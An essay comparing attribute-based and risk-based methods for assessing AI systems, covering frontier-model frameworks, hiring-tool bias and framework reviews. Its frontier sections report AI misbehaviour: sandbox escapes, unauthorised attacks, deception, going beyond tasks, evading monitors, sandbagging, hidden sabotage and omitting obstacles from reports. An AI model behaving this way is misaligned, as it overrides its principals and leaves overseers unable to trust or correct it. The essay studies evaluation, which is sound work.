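Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* offers some of the data such a test would need. It contains 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents, collected from public posts. A language model sorted them by type and severity, and rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports. A researcher would also have to account for how much people use each model, since a popular model can draw more complaints than a worse one that few people use.

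The reports are already useful for checking whether benchmarks cover the right problems. The classifier labelled 1,566 of them (43.4%) as overeagerness, 622 (17.2%) as destructive actions and 217 (6.0%) as reward hacking, so even a perfect test of reward hacking would cover only a small part of what these users complained about.

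## The most capable models: assessing risk when the use is not known

The developer of a general-purpose model has to decide whether to release it before knowing what people will use it for, which makes both approaches harder to apply. A risk assessor cannot start from a known group of people, such as the women who apply through the CV-screening tool. Someone who grades attributes can still test the model, but cannot judge how much robustness or fairness is enough without knowing the application.

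When a model's use is not known, developers and regulators mostly pick a few scenarios of severe harm in advance, work out which capabilities a model would need to cause them, and test for those capabilities. If a model reaches a set threshold, they judge whether the safeguards are strong enough and how much risk remains.

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how developers can meet these duties, and its safety and security chapter deals with severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of the framework it maintains under the code. The severe harms it covers include more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. It has four categories of risk:

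- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections
- loss of control, where people cannot reliably direct, change or shut down a model

Bias in hiring is not one of them, although a biased language model could affect applicants at thousands of employers. Those applicants would have to rely on the Act's rules for hiring tools for protection.

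OpenAI's procedure has six main steps:

1. Describe how each kind of harm could come about.
2. Test whether the model has the capabilities that those scenarios require, and estimate the severity and probability of the harm where possible.
3. Decide which risk tier the model has reached.
4. Add safeguards and judge the residual risk.
5. Deploy the model only if that risk is acceptable, and record why, including what could make the reasoning fail.
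6. Monitor the model after release, and report serious incidents to the authorities.

ISO/IEC's Guide 51 begins with a product's likely users and intended use. Here, the model's capabilities take their place. This table condenses OpenAI's tiers for three of the categories:

| Tier | Cyber offence | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps about as much as public sources, or gives some technical help with known methods | Gives little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Completes multi-step tasks, and deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it to |
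| 2 | Lets small groups carry out far more attacks, for example by automating them | Gives novices meaningful help with a known threat | Works about as well as a human expert, and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering without human help | Surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control |

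OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Its approach to manipulation is even less developed, because the company thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

The tiers describe what a model can do, which is only part of the risk. Harm also depends on how many people try to misuse the model and whether the safeguards stop them. The risk of loss of control also depends on how the model tends to behave. A model that could evade its monitors but never does might be in the same tier as one that often does.

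The framework's section on accepting risk gives no numerical limit. OpenAI calls the decision on whether a model has reached a threshold "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Like the screening tool's vendor under the AI Act, OpenAI decides how much risk is acceptable in a product it wants to sell.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

A capability test can easily underestimate what a model can do, because users may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools. OpenAI therefore treats a test result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may act as though the model has.

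Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a "Critical" capability, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model, because a model can cause harm before it has any customers, for example by escaping from a test environment.

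Crossing the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities raised the standard for GPT-6 Astra's safeguards but did not rule out its release. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Four weeks later, it concluded that the model did meet the threshold and released it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the added protections, which include stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's actions and written reasoning, and a test of alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend) that can block internal use.

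Before the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the model's safeguards. Two safeguards were supposed to stop biological misuse: the model's own refusals and separate classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early variant, with the classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

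All variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed that one layer was weak. The correction is encouraging, but a perfect result on the benchmark that exposed the problem is weaker evidence than a perfect result on new requests would be.

### The Berkeley profile

OpenAI's four categories leave out many ordinary failures. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, from the University of California, Berkeley, covers more of them by using a list of harms alongside a list of attributes. It follows NIST's four functions. Under the map function, developers look for factors that could make harm severe:

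- bias that affects many uses at once
- damage to democracy or to trust within society
- failures of robustness that affect many uses at once
- misuse with a large impact, such as help with weapons
- the ability to manipulate or deceive people harmfully
- loss of understanding and control of the system

Under the measure function, they rate the model on trustworthiness characteristics such as safety and reliability. They consider both kinds of result when deciding, under the manage function, whether to go ahead.

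The items about many uses at once are especially relevant to general-purpose models. Suppose a well-qualified woman applies to five employers, and each employer's tool has a 55% chance of leaving her off the shortlist. If the five tools make independent mistakes, the chance that all five reject her is

$$0.55^5 \approx 0.05$$

or about 5%. If all five run on the same model and rank her in the same way, the chance is 55%. Each employer could assess its own tool carefully and still miss this, because the extra harm comes from the other employers' choices.

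The profile also suggests that, when a developer cannot know every use, each organisation should take on the tasks for which it has substantially better information or capability than others. For example, a developer is better placed to test whether the model helps with weapons, while an employer is better placed to compare men's and women's shortlisting rates.

Developers should set limits in advance to prevent unacceptable risks. The profile repeats NIST's recommendation that, if catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage them. This is stricter than a rule covering only release, because it also applies to development. But the developer still has to decide when a catastrophic risk is "present", which is hard to do from capability tests alone.

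### From test results to a probability of harm

Analysts can estimate the risk from a capability by asking experts how much a model with certain test results would change a particular scenario. In an invented example, criminals try to extort money from hospitals by locking their computers. They make 100 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $10 million. A new model then solves a difficult task on a hacking benchmark. Three experts estimate how many attempts criminals would make with access to that model, and how many would succeed.

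The expected yearly damage is

$$H = N \times p \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $p$ is the share that succeed and $D$ is the damage from each success.

| Estimate | Attempts a year | Share that succeed | Expected damage | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 100 | 5% | $50 million | |
| Expert A | 110 | 6% | $66 million | $16 million |
| Expert B | 150 | 10% | $150 million | $100 million |
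| Expert C | 300 | 25% | $750 million | $700 million |

Expert C estimates a success rate about four times Expert A's and expects nearly three times as many attempts. Together, these differences make C's estimate of the total damage about 11 times A's. Once the damage that would have happened anyway is subtracted, C's estimate of the model's contribution is about 44 times A's. Moderate disagreements about each step can therefore produce a very large disagreement about the risk.

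The developer also has to choose how to combine the estimates. If it accepts up to $200 million of added damage a year, the median of $100 million is within the limit, but the average of $272 million is above it. Reporting only one of these figures would hide that the result depends on whether the developer uses the median or the average.

The calculation is still useful because it shows what the experts disagree about. If A and C differ mainly over the number of attempts, a survey of past attacks may help more than another hacking benchmark. The least reliable step is usually inferring from success on test tasks that the model would succeed against a real hospital, where staff may notice the attack. To check the estimates, someone would have to compare them with later attacks and find out which of those attacks used the model.

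OpenAI says it estimates severity and probability for three of its four risk categories, but its framework mainly expresses risk through capability tiers. Using tiers avoids a precise figure that the evidence may not support, but it also makes it hard to compare the remaining risk with an acceptable amount.

### Claude Mythos 5.2: low risk

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports that cover its whole range of models, and it expresses its overall judgement in words. In a report that covered Claude Opus 4.6, it went through the ways a misaligned model could cause harm, including by sabotaging research at other AI developers and decisions in major governments. Anthropic also considers safeguards before reaching an overall assessment, so its approach resembles a hazard analysis more than a benchmark.

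In February 2026, the company changed its policy to put less weight on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of one of its evaluations. One difficulty with thresholds is that a very capable model can get top marks on many of the tests, which then no longer show the limits of its abilities.

In April, Anthropic judged the risk from misaligned behaviour by Claude Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its general estimate of this risk to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic kept that rating in the documentation for its 5.1 models and explained that the incidents had made it less certain about the risk.

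In November, the company again rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, this time for Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, a model from June.

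The measured behaviour had improved greatly, but the rating did not return to "very low". Anthropic had changed the rating in August because of what it had learned from incidents, which no single test score reflects. The rating is therefore a risk estimate, with the model's properties as part of the evidence. The estimate is rough, since a reader cannot tell whether "low" means twice the probability of "very low" or a hundred times.

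### How test awareness weakens the evidence

Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

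The possible effect on a test result can be large. If $a$ is the share of tests in which the model suspects a test, the overall rate of unsafe behaviour is

$$r = a\,r_s + (1-a)\,r_u$$

where $r_s$ is the rate when it suspects a test and $r_u$ is the rate when it does not. Testers observe $r$, but for real use they may care more about $r_u$. In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it is suspicious, so that $r_s = 0$ and all the unsafe behaviour comes from the remaining tests. For an invented test with an overall rate of 1%, the upper limits are:

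| Share of tests in which the model is suspicious | Highest possible rate when it is not |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 96% | 25% |

These are limits rather than predictions, because a model can consider that a situation might be a test without believing that it is one, and a suspicious model may still behave as it otherwise would. Hsu and Arnesen found that six models behaved worse in OpenAI's tests than in comparable real situations, so a test can also overstate the danger.

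Testers could compare the cases where a model says it suspects a test with those where it doesn't, but at 96% only four cases in every hundred would be in the second group. Even in some of those, the model may suspect a test without saying so. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6 Astra was often silently aware of tests.

Bad behaviour in a test can be alarming even if the model suspects it is being tested. The UK institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, although it often appeared to know they were simulations. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the institute's Robert Kirk was still concerned because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it said were real. Test awareness therefore weakens a pass as evidence more than it weakens a failure, though a model that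 thinks nothing is at stake may also take risks it would otherwise avoid.

The sandbox result alone therefore cannot support a low rating for Mythos 5.2. Monitoring, access restrictions and experience from real use have to provide much of the support.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: below the bar

OpenAI based its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra more directly on a property of the model. The company had planned to release it in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that OpenAI found high levels of deception and that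 the model was willing to go beyond its task without checking back.

Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports from the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. That strength did not make up for the poor alignment results. In the terms of the earlier sections, alignment had its own threshold and was not averaged with other attributes.

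OpenAI could hardly have based this decision on its capability tiers, because they describe how well a model can deceive rather than how often it does so. But the alignment standard itself has a basis in risk. In describing the safeguards for Astra, OpenAI explains that a model with advanced cyber capabilities could cause harm through its own unauthorised actions, even if no user intended it. OpenAI therefore wants such models to meet a very high standard of alignment, with rapid detection and containment as a second layer of defence.

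The reason alignment needs a threshold is risk-based, but whether GPT-6.1 Astra met that threshold depended on a property of the model. The resulting rule for alignment is stricter than the one for capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with Critical cyber capabilities because it considered the added safeguards sufficient, but it did not release GPT-6.1 Astra based on safeguards alone.

One reason for a strict alignment standard may be that the safeguards were becoming less dependable. In its overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. But it was also better at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could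 deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage.

Outsiders can't easily tell where OpenAI sets its bar. The Associated Press gives neither a score nor a threshold for GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to OpenAI's documentation as quoted by Mowshowitz. This suggests that GPT-6 Astra's level of alignment was roughly enough for release. However, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work, showed more signs of test awareness, and was better at evading monitors in some tests. If OpenAI sets the bar by comparing a model with the previous one on tests that models increasingly recognise, a new model could clear it without being as safe in use as its predecessor.

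Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra but that a private company should not make such decisions. Developers have strong financial reasons to offer the best model available, and some users said after the announcement that they would switch to Anthropic's. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets the goal of a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company calls this an aspiration and says it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

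A safety case would resemble the written argument in the Fraunhofer catalogue. For GPT-6.1 Astra, it could have stated how much deception the tests found, how much was acceptable, and why monitoring could not make up for the difference. Outside experts could then have disputed the threshold as well as the result.

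## What the cases share and where they differ

The nine cases start from different questions and combine their findings in different ways:

| Case | Starting question | What it assesses | Role of context | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDE SPEC 90012 | How well does the product meet five values? | A product | None in the grades | Average within each value, no overall grade |
| Confiance.ai | How far does the system satisfy stakeholders? | A component or system | Shapes the attributes, scales and weights | Weighted sum, minimum or Choquet integral |
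| Canada's assessment and HUDERIA | Whom could the system harm, and how badly? | A system in its setting | Supplies many of the answers | Canada adds points, HUDERIA relies on judgement |
| Hazard analysis | What could go wrong, and why? | A process, including its people | Defines failures and losses | FMEA multiplies ratings, STPA has none |
| NIST framework | Which risks matter in this use? | A system and the organisation around it | Decides which characteristics matter | None |
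| Fraunhofer catalogue | How much damage could a failure do in each dimension? | One application | Sets the protection requirement | No formula, but one unacceptable risk means failure |
| EU AI Act | What is the system for? | A system with an intended purpose | Largely sets the risk class | None, as each duty applies separately |
| Language-model benchmarks | How does the model do on fixed tasks? | A model or agent | Small | Mostly averages and rates |
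| Frameworks for the most capable models | Could the model cause severe harm? | A model and its safeguards | A few scenarios chosen in advance | Overall judgement |

They also produce different results for different users, and few of them have had much testing:

| Case | Output | Main user | Evidence of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDE SPEC 90012 | Five grades from A to G | Manufacturers and buyers | No published test |
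| Confiance.ai | A score from 0 to 1 | Makers of safety-critical systems | Weld trial tested behaviour, not later defects |
| Canada's assessment and HUDERIA | A level, or rated impacts and a plan | Public bodies | No reported test of agreement or later harm |
| Hazard analysis | A list of failures or unsafe actions | Engineers | Hospital teams disagreed and missed a common failure |
| NIST framework | Documented risks and decisions | Any organisation | Pilot on chatbots, no published test of the framework |
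| Fraunhofer catalogue | A written argument and a verdict | Developers and assessors | Pilots without published figures |
| EU AI Act | Access to the market | Providers and authorities | None yet for hiring tools |
| Language-model benchmarks | Scores | Developers and buyers | Some comparison with real use, none with later harm |
| Frameworks for the most capable models | A decision on release | Developers and regulators | Tests that models may recognise |

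VDE's specification has an exact rule for combining grades, but the rule doesn't account for how people will use the product. The NIST framework and the Fraunhofer catalogue give a lot of weight to how a system is used but have no formula. A larger comparison found the same pattern.

### Twelve frameworks compared

In 2024, a team that included people who wrote the Fraunhofer catalogue compared how twelve frameworks combine separate risks into an overall result. The frameworks came from governments, standards bodies, industry associations and AI institutes. To find them, the team searched an OECD database for countries with at least five laws or policies on new technologies, searched the websites of the EU institutions, and went through earlier reviews. It left out academic proposals, companies' own methods, and questionnaires that gave no way to evaluate the answers.

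It compared four features:

| Feature | What the team looked for | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of risk | Whether risk includes benefits, and how much risk is tolerable | Only NIST's concept includes benefits; views on tolerable risk varied widely |
| Context | Whether the use changes how risks combine | It does so only in frameworks with general guidance |
| Numbers | Whether individual risks get numbers | Half the frameworks assign numbers to some risks, and four rely entirely on descriptive scales |
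| Aggregation | Whether there are detailed rules | Far fewer frameworks have a formula for combining risks than encourage numbers |

The detailed rules are of three kinds. VDE's specification takes averages, and Canada's assessment adds and subtracts points. The Alan Turing Institute's early proposal for HUDERIA and a scheme from Germany's Data Ethics Commission both take the maximum. How a system is used can change the individual risks that go into these rules, but it never changes the rules.

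Canada's assessment gives points for context, but it adds them to the total instead of using them to weight the other risks. The difference is between these two formulas:

$$S_{\text{added}} = c + \sum_i r_i \qquad\qquad S_{\text{weighted}} = \sum_i w_i(c)\,r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the score for risk $i$, $c$ describes the context, and $w_i(c)$ is the weight of risk $i$ in that context. Suppose one hiring tool scores 4 for bias and 1 for opacity, and another scores the reverse. Adding 5 points because the use is hiring brings both tools to 10, so the employer still can't tell which is worse. If the weights in hiring were 0.8 for bias and 0.2 for opacity, the first tool would score 3.4 and the second 1.6.

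The Confiance.ai method is a partial exception, since stakeholders can choose new weights for each use. But it has no rule for deriving the weights from the use, so someone has to work them out each time.

The team proposed that experts in a field such as recruitment set the weight of each kind of risk for a particular use. Developers could depart from those weights only if they gave reasons. Technical standards would separately list the ways each type of model can fail. Employers could then compare two hiring tools on the same terms, though they still couldn't compare a hiring tool with a medical device. The proposal seems sensible, but applicants and employers may disagree about the weights as much as they would about a permitted gap between men and women.

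### Similar labels, different contents

An earlier review, *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023), examined 16 frameworks collected in November 2022 and found that they gave little help with adapting them to a particular setting. Thirteen set out definite steps, and all thirteen relied on some form of questionnaire. Xia and colleagues warn that the answers can reflect the assessors' own biases and experience. Most of the frameworks were meant for any sector, so a hospital and an employer could get the same questions with little guidance on which mattered most to them.

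All 16 frameworks in the comparison considered weaknesses inside the system, and 15 considered outside sources of harm and who was exposed to them. Only two considered the risks that remain after a safeguard or that the safeguard itself creates. For example, correcting the screening tool's ranking creates an extra risk to personal data.

It is hard to tell a framework's method from its name. Xia and colleagues count the EU's ALTAI checklist as a risk assessment, although its questions follow seven attributes. In *Evaluation methods and frameworks*, Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues (2024) list ALTAI among methods for evaluating trustworthiness, but treat NIST's framework as only related to such methods.

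Attributes with the same name can also cover different things. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compares seven documents, including the AI Act, VDE SPEC 90012 and the Fraunhofer catalogue. It uses 24 criteria, such as whether transparency includes explaining individual outputs. At least two team members read each document and took disagreements to a larger group. If that group could not fully agree, they marked the answer "unclear".

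No two documents had a fully compatible concept of transparency. Nearly all of them included explanations of outputs, but they differed on who should get information:

- People whom a system affects but who do not use it, such as job applicants, appeared in every document except the ISO terminology standard.
- Testing and auditing organisations appeared explicitly in four.
- Only the AI Act and VDE's specification clearly included regulators.

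VDE's specification was also the only one that did not clearly link transparency to disclosing a system's purpose. This fits the specification's aim of describing a product independently of its risk. An employer who compared transparency grades from two frameworks could therefore be comparing measures of different things.

Risk-based frameworks have a similar problem. A comparison of twelve of them found that many did not define risk precisely and used "risk" and "impact" interchangeably. If one assessor uses "high risk" to mean severe harm and another uses it to mean severe and likely harm, they can agree on all the facts and still give different ratings.

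### From a fault to a harm

The same 2024 comparison borrows from safety engineering to divide risk into two stages. In the first, a system malfunctions or has an unwanted property, and in the second, this leads to harm. Safeguards can stop the first stage from leading to the second.

In the first stage for the screening tool, the model ranks a well-qualified woman too low. In the second, she loses the chance of an interview unless a recruiter notices the mistake. If the model ranks 100 such women too low and recruiters notice two of the mistakes, 98 women miss the shortlist. If recruiters noticed half the mistakes, only 50 women would miss it, although the model would be no fairer.

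Attributes such as accuracy, robustness and fairness mostly describe the first stage. To assess them, an assessor has to examine the data, the model and how the components interact. Harms belong to the second stage. An assessor can identify many of them from the intended use without knowing how the software works, but needs to understand the people it affects.

The division isn't perfect. Human oversight is an attribute on many lists, but its purpose is to keep a fault from causing harm. Privacy is also an attribute, but losing it is itself a harm, as when a person's medical records become public.

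The two stages can be combined in one formula:

$$P(H) = P(F)\,P(H \mid F) + P(\text{no } F)\,P(H \mid \text{no } F)$$

Here $F$ is a fault or unwanted property, $H$ is harm, and $P(H \mid F)$ is the probability of harm if $F$ is present. Attribute tests mostly help estimate $P(F)$, while safeguards reduce $P(H \mid F)$. The last term covers harm from a system that works as its makers intended.

Researchers have measured the first stage much more often than the link to the second. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical principles from 257 computing papers. More than half assess the model, and about a quarter assess how people and outputs interact. Among the fairness measures, 87.5% assess the model or its output.

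Rismani and colleagues found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. None of the papers they reviewed discussed how its proposed measures could support long-term monitoring. The review covered papers up to August 2023, plus some that experts recommended, so later work may have filled part of the gap. But the review suggests that assessors who infer harm from a fairness score usually have to guess the connection.

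### Whether attributes and risks are two views of one thing

Mattioli and colleagues think any attribute can generally be viewed in terms of quality or of risk. Other work supports this. Xia and colleagues match each of eight principles with the risks it should reduce. Fairness, for example, reduces the risk of unfair treatment, and the right to contest a decision reduces the risk that people have no remedy. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* lists robustness as a trustworthiness characteristic and failures of robustness across many uses as a severe harm factor.

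Rismani and colleagues connect the two approaches by treating an attribute as a hazard when it falls outside an acceptable range, so the assessor needs a threshold as well as a measurement. One common rule of thumb requires a disadvantaged group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. The screening tool's figure is 70%, so its selection rates would count as a hazard under this rule. However, only 213 of the 791 measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting them, so for most measures the assessor would first have to decide what result counts as a hazard. Few of the papers that gave a criterion discussed where to set the threshold.

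A larger difficulty is that some harms do not come from a missing attribute. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* points out that software that recognises people in camera images can perform the same function in two applications but pose different risks. For instance, a factory could use it to stop a machine when a worker gets too close, and an authoritarian government could use it to track peaceful demonstrators. In the second use, higher accuracy can make the harm worse.

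These invented figures compare that use with a spam filter whose decisions nobody can explain:

| System | Fault or unwanted property | How often it occurs | Harm when it occurs | Harm when it doesn't | Overall probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque spam filter | Nobody can explain the decision | 100% | 0.1% | Does not apply | 0.1% |
| Tracking demonstrators | The software identifies the wrong person | 10% | 20% | 50% | 47% |
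| The same software after an improvement | The software identifies the wrong person | 1% | 20% | 50% | 49.7% |

The spam filter lacks an attribute but does little harm, because people can usually recover a misplaced email. The tracking software does more harm as it becomes more accurate, because the government finds more of the people it is looking for.

The tracking software could also be described as lacking another attribute, such as respect for human rights. An assessor can grade that attribute only by knowing who will use the software and for what, so grading it means doing much of a risk assessment and reporting the result as an attribute.

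A missing attribute, such as transparency, can do little harm itself but still hide a more serious problem. If the spam filter systematically blocked messages from small businesses, for example, its opacity would make that harder to discover.

Mattioli and colleagues' claim that an attribute can be expressed as the risk of a system falling short of it therefore holds up fairly well. It does not follow that every risk can be expressed as a shortfall in an attribute, at least not in one that describes the system apart from its use.

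An assessor who translates from one description to the other also loses information. If two hiring tools both have an acceptable risk of discrimination but one is considerably fairer, an assessment that records only "acceptable" hides the difference that fairness scores would show. The scores could also help an employer who has a different idea of what is acceptable. An unjust decision can also disappear from the record if it has no bad consequences, as in the earlier example of the applicant who had lost interest in the job.

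In the other direction, an assessor might start from the harm that a well-qualified woman loses an interview, and translate it into grades for fairness, accuracy and human oversight. Three mediocre grades would not show that they concern the same woman, how many others are in her position, or that the harm occurs because the tool ranks her wrongly and the recruiter doesn't check the ranking. A single number for fairness wouldn't solve this. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that neither high overall accuracy nor equal figures for different groups is enough to establish fairness. The screening tool could shortlist 20% of women and 20% of men and still pass over the best-qualified women.

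### Choosing an approach for a decision

Which approach to start with depends on the decision:

| Decision | Start with | What the other approach adds |
|---|---|---|
| Which product to buy | Attributes | Which weaknesses would matter in the buyer's own use |
| What to aim for in design | Risks | Attributes turn the aims into targets that engineers can test |
| Whether to deploy a system | Risks | Test results show how likely some failures are |
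| Whether to certify a product | Attributes | The use determines how strict the requirements should be |
| Which systems to regulate | Risks | Attributes provide duties that authorities can check |

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which makes the case for independent certification, argues that buyers can rank systems only if assessments give standardised results. Risk assessments that vendors each wrote for a different customer would be of little help. But buyers still have to interpret standardised results. Under the *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), auditors check a service against criteria such as robustness, data quality and bias, and customers use the result in their own risk analysis.

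Buyers also need to know whether a result still applies after an update. The European Commission (2025) has drafted model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI outside the high-risk class, and the clauses define the system to include its new versions. Xia and colleagues found that only three of the 16 frameworks they reviewed considered the people responsible for buying AI, so many buyers will have to adapt a method written for developers.

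Developers need targets they can test during development. "Do not harm applicants" is too vague, but "shortlist equally qualified men and women at rates no more than 3 percentage points apart" is measurable. Developers can use the possible harm to decide which targets to set and how strict to make them. Starting with a list of attributes makes this harder, because such lists tend to present every item as something to achieve. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) observes that the literature offers no structured way to describe how organisations handle trade-offs when they can achieve each property only partly.

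A decision to deploy concerns one system in one place, so comparing systems matters less than finding serious problems. In the German car industry's guide to AI in quality management, VDA's *AI in QM Yellow Volume* (2026), the company first determines the project's risk class and then assesses the system against the relevant requirements. An AI tool that inspects brakes could reasonably need stronger evidence than one that drafts meeting notes.

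Certifiers need requirements that different assessors can apply in the same way. CDT (2025), a US digital-rights organisation, notes that assessment against defined standards can lead to consequences such as compulsory repairs or exclusion from a market. Those consequences would be hard to justify if the requirements changed with each assessor. However, a certificate for a face-recognition model cannot establish that every later use is acceptable. Certifiers can limit the certificate to a stated purpose, or certify only the model and leave others to assess its use.

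Canada's national standards council ran a pilot that tested a draft standard for how organisations manage AI, alongside criteria for certifying AI products (SCC, 2024). One aim was to work out how the standard related to the government's impact assessment. A company can have a sound management process and still produce an unfair tool, so a certificate for one should not replace a check of the other.

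Regulators must decide where to intervene before they can inspect anything. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance* (2023) reported that the EU, the United States, Brazil and Canada were making risk or impact assessments compulsory for various systems. Legislators can use risk to concentrate on hiring tools and leave spam filters alone, but inspectors still need specific duties to enforce, such as keeping logs or testing for bias.

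*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argued that the Commission's original requirement to reduce risks as far as possible would not necessarily promote trustworthiness. The paper favored a standard of reasonableness, with regulators and other stakeholders having a say in which risks are acceptable.

### Using both approaches on one system

Hardly any studies compare the two approaches on the same system. One study came fairly close by applying four ethics frameworks with very different styles to an AI system from a Canadian healthcare start-up before its launch. The researchers acted as outside auditors and compared what it was like to use each framework and to receive the results.

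The study concluded that different types of framework suit different stages of a product's development. It also found that a "feel-good factor" from doing an assessment was common across the frameworks. A company could therefore be pleased with an assessment that missed its most serious problem. Because the study compared experiences, it is better evidence of how usable the frameworks are than of how well they predict harm.

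Another group combined a fundamental rights assessment with an ISO/IEC standard for assessing AI, and linked the duties in both to measurable indicators such as robustness and transparency. The group tried the combined method on software that supports clinical decisions, under simulated stress. The test shows that an assessor can use rights and technical measures together, but it does not show what either would have missed alone.

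Scher and colleagues reviewed seven frameworks and concluded that the only way to find out whether they cover each dimension in enough detail is to apply them to many systems. They published their paper with SGS, a testing company that could profit from more assessments, but their point is hard to dispute.

Researchers could adapt the design of a Norwegian study in which three researchers and the provider separately used the ALTAI checklist to assess the same product recommender, on a platform where consumers trade with each other. Several teams could grade the screening tool's attributes while several others analysed its hazards, without seeing each other's work. The researchers would first compare the problems each team found, such as the missing bias analysis or the recruiters who accept nearly every ranking. Reviewers who had not seen any of the assessments could then follow the rejected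 applications for a year and count the well-qualified people the tool had left out. Repeating this on many hiring tools would show which approach gives better warning of that harm.
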